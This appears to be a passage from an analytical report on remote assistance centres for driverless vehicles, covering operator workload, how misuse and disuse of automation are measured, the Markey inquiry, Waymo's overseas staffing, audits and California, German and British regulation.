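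**Leaving operators whatever the software can't do** is the mistake Bainbridge described in 1983. In a remote operation centre, designers make it when they send operators a question only because the software failed to answer it, without checking that people can do better. An operator who gets the same blurred picture as the software may just guess. A centre can check by measuring how often operators are right on each type of request. If they do no better than the software, the centre should give them better information or have the vehicle wait.

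Staffing for average demand leaves operators overwhelmed during events such as the San Francisco blackout. Waymo told the senator that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. This should work well on normal days, but it won't cover a blackout unless the forecast includes one. No centre can hire enough people for every surge, so a shortage alone is not abuse. It becomes abuse if managers have no plan for taking vehicles off the road and expect operators to cope by working faster.

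**Rewarding speed** can discourage operators from checking. Waymo measures its operators by "correctness and handling time". Motional measures successful assistance and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Managers need these times to plan staffing, but speed is much easier to observe than care. Suppose an operator in the illustrative fleet replays the video before every answer, which adds ten seconds to the usual 40 and halves the operator's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If reviewers check one request in 50, they will find only one fewer mistake in 10,000 requests, or about 35 shifts' work, but the operator's handling time will be 25 per cent longer from the first day. A centre can avoid punishing such operators by using handling times only for planning, or by comparing operators only on requests that reviewers have checked for accuracy.

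Naming a supervisor doesn't make anyone safer if that person has no time to supervise. In the illustrative fleet, ten operators together handle about 430 requests an hour, so one person responsible for all their answers would have about eight seconds for each. The supervisor could realistically check a sample, deal with difficult cases and stop the service if necessary. These duties are useful, but the job description shouldn't present them as approval of every answer.

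### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person in an automated system may "bear the brunt of moral and legal responsibility" when the whole system fails, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. This can happen by accident or on purpose, and it protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

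The Gaithersburg accident was nearly another example. The metro's deputy general manager for operations told investigators that the controller should have acted as soon as T-111 reported 75 mph. But the NTSB found no written instruction to do so, and the unwritten guidance was not to stop trains for that reason. The deputy himself had apparently originated the policy of automatic driving. A less thorough investigation might have accepted his account and blamed the controller. The NTSB named failures by management and the board of directors as the probable cause, and concluded that the dead operator had acted in line with his limited experience.

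Elish's idea only partly fits remote operators. The operator who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin controlled only that one-word answer. Engineers had chosen the question, the pictures and the rule that let the car act on the answer, yet a trade magazine's headline blamed human error. However, regulators and the senator's office have directed their questions mainly at Waymo, so the operator has not shielded the company from scrutiny. The operator may also deserve some blame. Someone who has a clear view and enough time but answers without looking has made a real mistake, even if they had limited control over the car.

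Waymo says its cars decide whether to accept an operator's advice. If so, the company can't reasonably put all the blame on an operator whose bad advice a car accepted. Tesla's operators can sometimes drive a car directly, so they may bear more responsibility, but only for hazards they had a fair chance of seeing.

Blame inside a company also affects safety. Waymo withdraws an operator's certification immediately after a mistake, which gives operators a reason to hide errors that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. A centre could combine the two approaches by retraining operators who report their own mistakes, without cutting their pay or marking their record.

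### Senator Markey's investigation

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often operators helped the vehicles, per mile or per trip, and how often the operators' input changed a vehicle's plan. None of the companies gave figures. His office argues that if the cars need frequent help, the companies have exaggerated the cars' autonomy.

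Several companies replied that such figures were trade secrets. Waymo wrote that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. Nuro warned that disclosing operational details could create security weaknesses. The concern about competitors is plausible, because a falling request rate would show how fast a company's software was improving. May Mobility's objection that the numbers lack a standard definition is weaker, since each company could have published its own definition with its number.

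Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most requests before an operator answers. That is a fair objection to using the number to measure autonomy. But Markey had also asked how often human input changed the plan, a figure that largely avoids this problem, and Waymo declined to disclose that too. Outsiders need both figures to judge the operators' workload, because even a request that the car resolves itself takes up an operator's time if the operator has begun to study it.

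The companies' assurance that operators mainly give advice makes delays less worrying, but it doesn't show that the advisers have enough time or information.

Some companies reported that their vehicles need less help than before. Motional cited a fall in unusual static obstacles from about 90 to 6 per cent of its remote interactions. These are shares of the total, so we can't tell from them how many requests there were. The table shows two hypothetical cases that both fit Motional's percentages.

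| Requests per 1,000 miles | 2022 | 2026, if other requests stayed the same | 2026, if other requests grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Static obstacles** | 90 | 0.6 | 6 |
| **Everything else** | 10 | 10 | 94 |
| **Total** | 100 | 10.6 | 100 |

The need for help fell by almost 90 per cent in the first case, but in the second it didn't fall, and operators had to deal with a different mix of problems. Motional said its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, so a real improvement is likely, but its size can't be known without the totals. Waymo said its requests per mile had fallen materially, also without giving a figure.

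Waymo's main evidence of safety is that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over their first 127 million driverless miles. This figure covers the whole service, including operators' help, so it can't show how much the cars depend on operators or whether the operators' jobs are well designed. The Washington metro's automatic system also had a good record until managers used it in conditions where people had normally taken over.

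### The dispute over staff in the Philippines

Waymo was the only company of the seven with operators outside the United States. About half of its operators work in two cities in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through contractors. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey calls this risky, citing the longer delay, the exposure to foreign laws and weaker data protection, and the operators' Philippine rather than American driving licences.

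The delay is the weakest of these objections. Waymo's median one-way latency is 100 milliseconds longer from abroad, which adds a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. Waymo argued that network distance matters more than physical distance and pointed out that its American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. The risk to data security is more serious in principle, but the senator's report doesn't cite a breach.

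The licence matters because traffic rules differ between countries. Many countries, for example, don't require traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus. But a licence is only indirect evidence that someone knows the rules. Motional told the senator's office that a few of its operators have no licence because of a physical disability, and the office treated this as a very different matter. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff on local road rules. Waymo could settle much of the argument by publishing the results of a test that all its operators take.

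The Austin case is not evidence against overseas staffing, because the operator was in Michigan, and one mistake does not show that American operators are worse. A fair comparison would require each centre's error rates on the same types of request, since Waymo gives the most complex requests only to staff in the United States.

One possible advantage of working from the Philippines is that operators could cover American nights without working through their own, since 2 am in San Francisco is 5 or 6 pm in Manila. Waymo did not say whether it plans shifts this way. Overseas staffing would be abuse if managers ignored its effect on operators' performance, for instance by giving them questions about school buses without checking that they knew the rule, but the operators' location alone does not show that managers did so.

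### When is "abuse" a fair description?

Automation is not abusive under the 1997 definition just because it has gone wrong, replaced jobs or made a company secretive. A manager who studies the effects on operators and makes a reasonable choice that turns out to be wrong has made a mistake, but has not abused automation.

Refusing to automate does not prove that managers care about operators, either. According to Trains' *Metrorail rail operator who used automated system is out, safety agency says*, the Washington metro switched off automatic driving after the 2009 collision near Fort Totten. The metro kept it off long after it was clear that it had not caused the crash. This resembles disuse, although managers made the choice instead of operators.

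A checklist also has to suit the operator's role. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard requires that an automated system show users what it is doing, report failures and allow manual override. The metro's trains had a manual mode, but managers had largely forbidden its use, so inspecting the equipment alone would have missed the problem. Aurora's trucks would fail the override test because nobody can drive them remotely, but Aurora excluded remote driving on security grounds, and its operators are not responsible for steering. These operators do need a reliable way to send a truck a warning or keep it from moving when they see danger.

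The questions below apply to any change in automation, staffing or operators' authority. The last column gives the answers for the metro's ban on manual driving.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Answer at the metro |
|---|---|---|
| **Did anyone test the change with operators in difficult conditions?** | A test report dated before the change | Only limited, undocumented trials |
| **Did safety and training staff review it?** | Their written comments | No |
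| **Can the responsible person act in time without asking permission?** | Written rules, and drills that use them | Only in an emergency, which nobody had defined |
| **Does that person have the necessary time and information?** | Timed exercises and recordings of screens | The train operator did not know about the ban |
| **Can people slow down or object without being punished?** | Performance measures, and what happened to those who objected | The controller feared for his job |
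| **Did managers track the effects and respond?** | Figures from before and after, with the decisions that followed | No, even though overruns rose sharply |

One bad answer may reflect an ordinary oversight, especially if managers correct it quickly. Several bad answers, or one that managers fail to correct after clear warnings, justify the term "abuse". The metro's ban easily meets that standard. After the crash, the metro reminded train operators that they must stop if anyone, whatever their rank, orders them to do something unsafe. It also limited trains to 49 mph in bad weather.

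The published evidence doesn't justify the same charge against any of the seven companies. Waymo changed its procedures after the San Francisco blackout, which is how managers should respond to a warning. But Waymo doesn't explain in its letter how it balances correctness against handling time, or whether operators are penalised for taking longer over a difficult picture. "Abuse" would be the right word if its records showed that careful operators regularly received worse reviews than fast ones, and that managers knew this but left the measure unchanged.

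## Checking a centre: measures, audits and legal duties

A centre's records can show whether it penalises careful operators, but only if someone tracks the right measures. Overall accuracy is the easiest figure to report but one of the least informative.

### Measuring misuse and disuse from a log

Suppose an inspector draws 1,000 proposed paths at random from a centre's log, and reviewers decide whether each one was right. These results are invented.

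| | Operator relied on the vehicle | Operator intervened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle right** | 900 | 40 | 940 |
| **Vehicle wrong** | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Following Dzindolet and colleagues, the inspector calculates each error as a share of the cases in which it could have occurred:

$$\text{misuse} = \frac{15}{60} = 25\% \qquad \text{disuse} = \frac{40}{940} \approx 4.3\%$$

The operators made the right choice in 945 of 1,000 cases, an overall score of 94.5 per cent, but they approved a quarter of the bad paths. Someone who approved every path without looking would score 94 per cent.

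The misuse figure is also less certain than the disuse figure, because it comes from only 60 cases. The true misuse rate could plausibly be from 16 to 37 per cent, while disuse is probably between 3 and 6 per cent. Halving the uncertainty about misuse would take about 4,000 random cases. An inspector could do it with fewer reviews by adding cases in which the vehicle was probably wrong, such as those followed by hard braking, as long as the estimate is corrected for this deliberate selection.

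Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result even more. If they wrongly marked 2 per cent of the 940 good paths as bad, they would add 19 cases to the second row, and the operators would have approved about 18 of them. Measured misuse would rise from 25 to 42 per cent, even though the operators had done nothing differently. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first marks as a vehicle error.

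Reviewers should also check what the operator did instead, because the operator may have replaced one unsafe path with another. A log of requests leaves out vehicles that should have requested help but didn't, so the inspector also needs a random sample of driving without any requests.

### Hindsight and blind review

People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how easy the ending was to foresee. This hindsight bias makes reviewers too harsh after an accident and too lenient when a careless decision did no harm.

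Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney showed a closely related effect in 1991. They asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had been injured. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the care was the same. The share of care ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was described as permanent. Knowing the outcome would probably also influence someone reviewing a remote operator's approval of a path, especially if they could watch a video of the crash.

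Blind review limits this by separating whether the vehicle was right from whether the operator should have known. Reviewers should use all the available evidence, including what happened later, to decide whether the vehicle was right. Whether the operator should have known depends on what the screen showed. To assess this, the centre can cut the recording at the moment the operator answered, hide the answer and the outcome, and mix the case with ordinary ones. The reviewers then answer the request themselves, in the time the operator had.

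In the example, the inspector could show the 15 wrongly approved paths to fresh reviewers in this way. If most reviewers also approved six of them, the operators probably lacked the information to judge those six correctly, and the centre should look at its cameras and displays. For the other nine, the inspector should look more closely at what the operators were doing.

Blind review has limits. Reviewers know they are in a review, so they are likely to be more alert than an operator in the seventh hour of a shift. They may also recognise a case that staff at the centre have discussed, which is a good reason to use outside reviewers for serious accidents.

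### Other measures worth having

MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, recommends that operations centres use both real-time and post-processed metrics, and warns that the data is difficult to obtain and validate. A shift manager needs real-time metrics to see the current queue, but misuse can only be detected in later review.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
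| **Requests per mile** | How much help the vehicles seek | It falls when vehicles drive more easy miles |
| **Waiting-time percentiles** | Long waits that an average hides | They look better if the centre leaves out requests that vehicles withdrew |
| **Share of advice rejected** | How often the software and the operators disagree | A low share can mean good advice or weak checks |
| **Response in a surge** | Whether the centre can cope, or stop the service in time | Staff do better in a drill they expect |
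| **Planted events detected** | Whether operators are really checking | Obvious events produce flattering scores |

Senator Markey failed to get figures for requests per mile from the companies. If they published them, the figures would need careful reading because the rate depends on where the cars drive. If cars send ten requests per 1,000 miles in cities and one per 1,000 miles on motorways, moving the fleet from city streets alone to an even mix would cut its rate from 10 to 5.5 without any improvement in the software. A centre should report the rate by type of road, and count separately the requests that vehicles sent, the requests that operators answered and the answers that changed the vehicle's plan.

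A high enough percentile shows how long the slowest requests wait. If 9,800 of 10,000 requests wait five seconds and the other 200 wait three minutes, the average is 8.5 seconds and the median is five. The 95th percentile, the wait that 95 per cent of requests don't exceed, is also five seconds, but the 99th is three minutes.

The most useful results from a surge test are how many vehicles are standing still after five, ten and thirty minutes, and how long the manager takes to suspend the service. A centre can measure both in a simulator with whichever staff are on duty.

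Measuring how often operators miss faults requires planting a large number of them. Operators who catch all of 30 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of 10 per cent. They would have to catch about 300 without a miss before a rate below 1 per cent became likely.

### California's stoppage count

California regulators have tried to measure how often driverless cars get stuck. In a 2024 decision, the California Public Utilities Commission defined a "stoppage event" as a stop that lasts for a specified time and from which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Outside assistance includes remote advice and visits from staff or the fire service. The time is measured from when the car stops, even if it stopped for an ordinary reason, until it moves again.

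Companies report combined figures for stops of at least 30 seconds, including the mean and median time to resolve them and the percentage that needed manual removal. They report each stop of at least two minutes in passenger service separately, giving the place, the start and end times, how the stop ended, and whether the car was blocking a traffic lane, a crosswalk or a fire station. Anyone with access to these separate reports can also calculate percentiles from the start and end times.

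The definition was a compromise. The commission's staff had proposed a report whenever a car reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that somebody had to retrieve. San Francisco thought even a record of every call for remote assistance could be helpful.

Waymo fairly objects that it can't always tell whether a car needed help, since a car may get an answer just before it would have driven off by itself. Waymo adds that certainty would require an expert to review each stop by hand, but regulators could use a sample instead. If experts examined a random 200 of the 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout, they could estimate the share that needed help to within about seven percentage points.

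The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since adopted a narrower measure. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a "vehicle immobilization" is a stop in an active traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Under this definition, the blackout would have produced no more than about 60 immobilizations, because after every other stop the car drove on by itself. A car that blocked a junction until it received an operator's advice, then drove on by itself, would not count. However, the new reports must show whether several of a company's cars were immobilized at the same time, which should make a common cause easier to spot.

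Neither measure captures the quality of an operator's answer. A wrong answer that sends a car past a school bus ends the stop sooner, so it would slightly improve the company's figures. An inspector who relies on stoppage figures should also ask for accuracy figures.

The public may see little of this data. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its blackout total but says its regular stoppage figures are confidential. When companies warned that the figures could mislead people, the commission called the concern premature and said it could decide later how much to publish. According to written answers to the US Senate on Newly Possible, safety data must be available and verifiable to be credible, and must include failures as well as successes.

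### What auditors have checked

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it was the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of its remote assistance and of its safety case programme. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, carried out the audits.

TÜV SÜD reviewed training and working practices for Waymo's remote assistance and spent several days observing the operation. It concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's (AVSC) 2023 best practice on remote assistance. For the safety case programme, it examined policy documents and interviewed staff.

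Having an outsider watch operators at work is useful because it can reveal that they don't follow a written procedure. But Waymo's announcement gives no error rates, waiting times or results from a surge, and a centre can follow its procedures perfectly while its operators approve a quarter of the bad paths.

The San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's operators about a month after the announcement, and an operator gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus a few weeks later. TÜV SÜD had also evaluated Waymo's programme for first responders, yet the hotline for them failed to cope during the blackout. The auditors were checking conformity with guidance, so these failures don't prove that the auditors made a mistake. They do mean that a manager or regulator shouldn't treat such an audit as evidence of performance.

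Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, thinks industry guidance on remote assistance needs a lot of work before it addresses practical safety concerns. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, points out that neither the AVSC's guidance nor TÜV SÜD's audits settle who legally counts as the driver when remote advice changes what a vehicle does.

### California's rules for remote staff

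California has the most detailed rules for the robotaxi centres discussed so far, with separate requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers. The California DMV announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff requirements to commercial services as to testing.

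The California DMV's rules set no maximum number of vehicles per operator, but they require a company to describe how it assigns requests and how it calculates the number of assistants who must be available. This is sensible, because workloads can differ greatly at the same ratio. It is harder to see why the final text asks for less detail about what happens when a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. The marked-up draft from the California DMV (2026) contains wording that would have required companies to describe response times and the number and location of staff, while the adopted version mentions only staff roles and responsibilities. An inspector should still ask for the response times, staff numbers and locations.

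Remote assistants need a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request they answer. Companies must keep an up-to-date list of which assistants may answer which types of request. The section on assistants doesn't require a record of each answer, although an inspector would need one to calculate misuse.

Remote drivers also need a state permit and three years with a licence. They can have no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. Companies must describe how they will limit remote drivers' fatigue, but the section on assistants has no such requirement, even though a tired assistant can misread a scene too. According to the Assembly's paper, remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no equivalent limit.

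The DMV told the Assembly that a foreign licence counts as valid, so a company may run its centre abroad.

Every remote assistant must be able to immobilize the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its path. Operators could use this power needlessly, so centres will need to measure unnecessary stops as a form of disuse of automation, along with the needless rejection of proposed paths.

The rules also set time limits, but only for helping the emergency services. Since July 2026, a company applying for driverless testing with light vehicles has had to certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. The same limit applies to the voice link in the car. If officials declare an area off limits, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it, though a car stuck in a queue may take much longer to get out. The emergency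 services can check the 30-second limit by timing their own calls, without relying on a company's figures.

No rule limits how long a stopped car may wait for an operator. A universal limit might do harm, since operators could meet it by answering without checking the situation. Requiring centres to report the 95th and 99th percentile waiting times would put less pressure on operators.

The DMV could previously do little except suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now reduce the company's fleet or restrict where, when and in what weather it operates. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but according to the Assembly's paper, these notices carry no specified penalty.

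### Other road laws

Germany and Britain assign responsibility differently. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving creates the role of technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed companies to take responsibility for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge.

| | California | Germany | Britain |
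|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles per operator** | No limit; companies explain how they set staffing | No fixed limit in the Act | Left to regulations |
| **Qualifications** | Licence, training and certification by type of request | Technical qualification, training and a licence for the type of vehicle, under a 2022 ordinance | The company needs a licence; details left to regulations |
| **Location** | Foreign centres allowed | Not specified in the Act | Left to regulations |
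| **Response** | 30 seconds for emergency services | Without delay when the vehicle signals a need or reaches a minimal risk condition | The company must detect and respond to problems |
| **Records** | Certifications and immobilizations | Interventions, commands sent to the vehicle, and network delay | Details left to regulations, with offences for false or withheld safety information |

German law comes closest to setting out in statute how the car and operator must communicate. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it has to suggest possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough information to judge them. It must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse any that would endanger people. Like the robotaxi companies' own checks on advice, this works only for dangers the software can recognise. The law's record-keeping duty may be more valuable, because a log of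 commands and delays would help settle most questions about a wrong answer.

The British Act makes the company responsible for detecting problems as well as responding to them. A company whose operators only answer requests from vehicles would therefore have to show that something else, such as monitoring software, detects problems when a vehicle doesn't send a request.

In the United States, the federal proposals have been more general. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 as a bill to speed up deployment by setting federal safety standards and strengthening the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The Stay in Your Lane Act, which Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would restrict vehicles to the conditions their makers designed them for. That could reduce requests for help, but the bill wouldn't regulate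 staffing. Markey's office has also called for "the utmost level of transparency" from manufacturers.

### Ships and drones

In 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. Its working group had agreed in 2023 that every such ship needs a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene when necessary. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at any time. These principles don't set the number of ships per operator. The existing international training convention covers seafarers who serve on board, so it doesn't provide a qualification for someone who has only worked in a centre.

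US rules for small drones are stricter about how many vehicles one person may control. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107, a certified remote pilot must keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time, unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025, the agency proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. It would move responsibility from the pilot to the company, which would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators and keep records of flights, maintenance and training. The coordinators would not need pilot certificates.

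California took a similar step with remote assistants. In both cases, the regulator would check the organisation more closely than the individual. This makes sense if the main risks come from staffing, screens and procedures, but it only works if someone actually checks the organisation.

### Wansley's proposal and the case against more rules

The law professor Matthew Wansley wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks before they cause accidents, while letting companies decide how to manage them. Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his essay, which calls remote staff "remote facilitators" and treats their role as safety-critical whether they advise or drive. He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing (electronically closing an area to driverless vehicles).

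California already has geofencing. The other two proposals, adversarial audits and emergency simulations, would fill the main gap left by TÜV SÜD's kind of audit, because they could test how a centre performs. In an adversarial audit, for example, an inspector might send operators 300 recorded scenes, each containing a hidden problem, mixed with ordinary requests. At 40 seconds each, the scenes would take 3 hours 20 minutes of operator time, or about three minutes at each of 70 desks, and no vehicle would have to move. An emergency simulation could show how long the shift manager takes to suspend the service.

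After the blackout, San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, asked the state for a similar rule, which would require companies to prepare emergency operations plans appropriate to their size. A regulator would still need to test the plans, because a company may write a plan it cannot carry out.

Waymo sees no need for new rules of this kind. It told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking to address, and pointed to the improvements it had already made and its round-the-clock team of incident managers. But the new alerts and blackout maps don't prepare Waymo for a surge with a different cause, which an outside test could simulate.

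The California DMV argued more generally against close regulation when it dropped a plan to give each remote assistant a permit. It argued in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that assistants only provide guidance while the vehicle keeps continuous control, and that permits would burden companies because staff change often. Changing Lanes likewise treats a vehicle's request for help as a sign of good design.

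In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman objects that the industry is trying "to have it both ways, leaving nobody accountable". If the assistants have no role in safety, nobody has to answer for their mistakes, even though the cars act on what the assistants tell them. The Austin case supports this objection.

The DMV may still have been right about permits. A permit mainly lets the state check someone's driving record, and a driving record, like a licence, is weak evidence of skill at interpreting a scene on a screen. Wansley's audits would test that skill directly. Companies could keep hiring and training operators as they liked, but they would have to let an inspector see those operators' failures.
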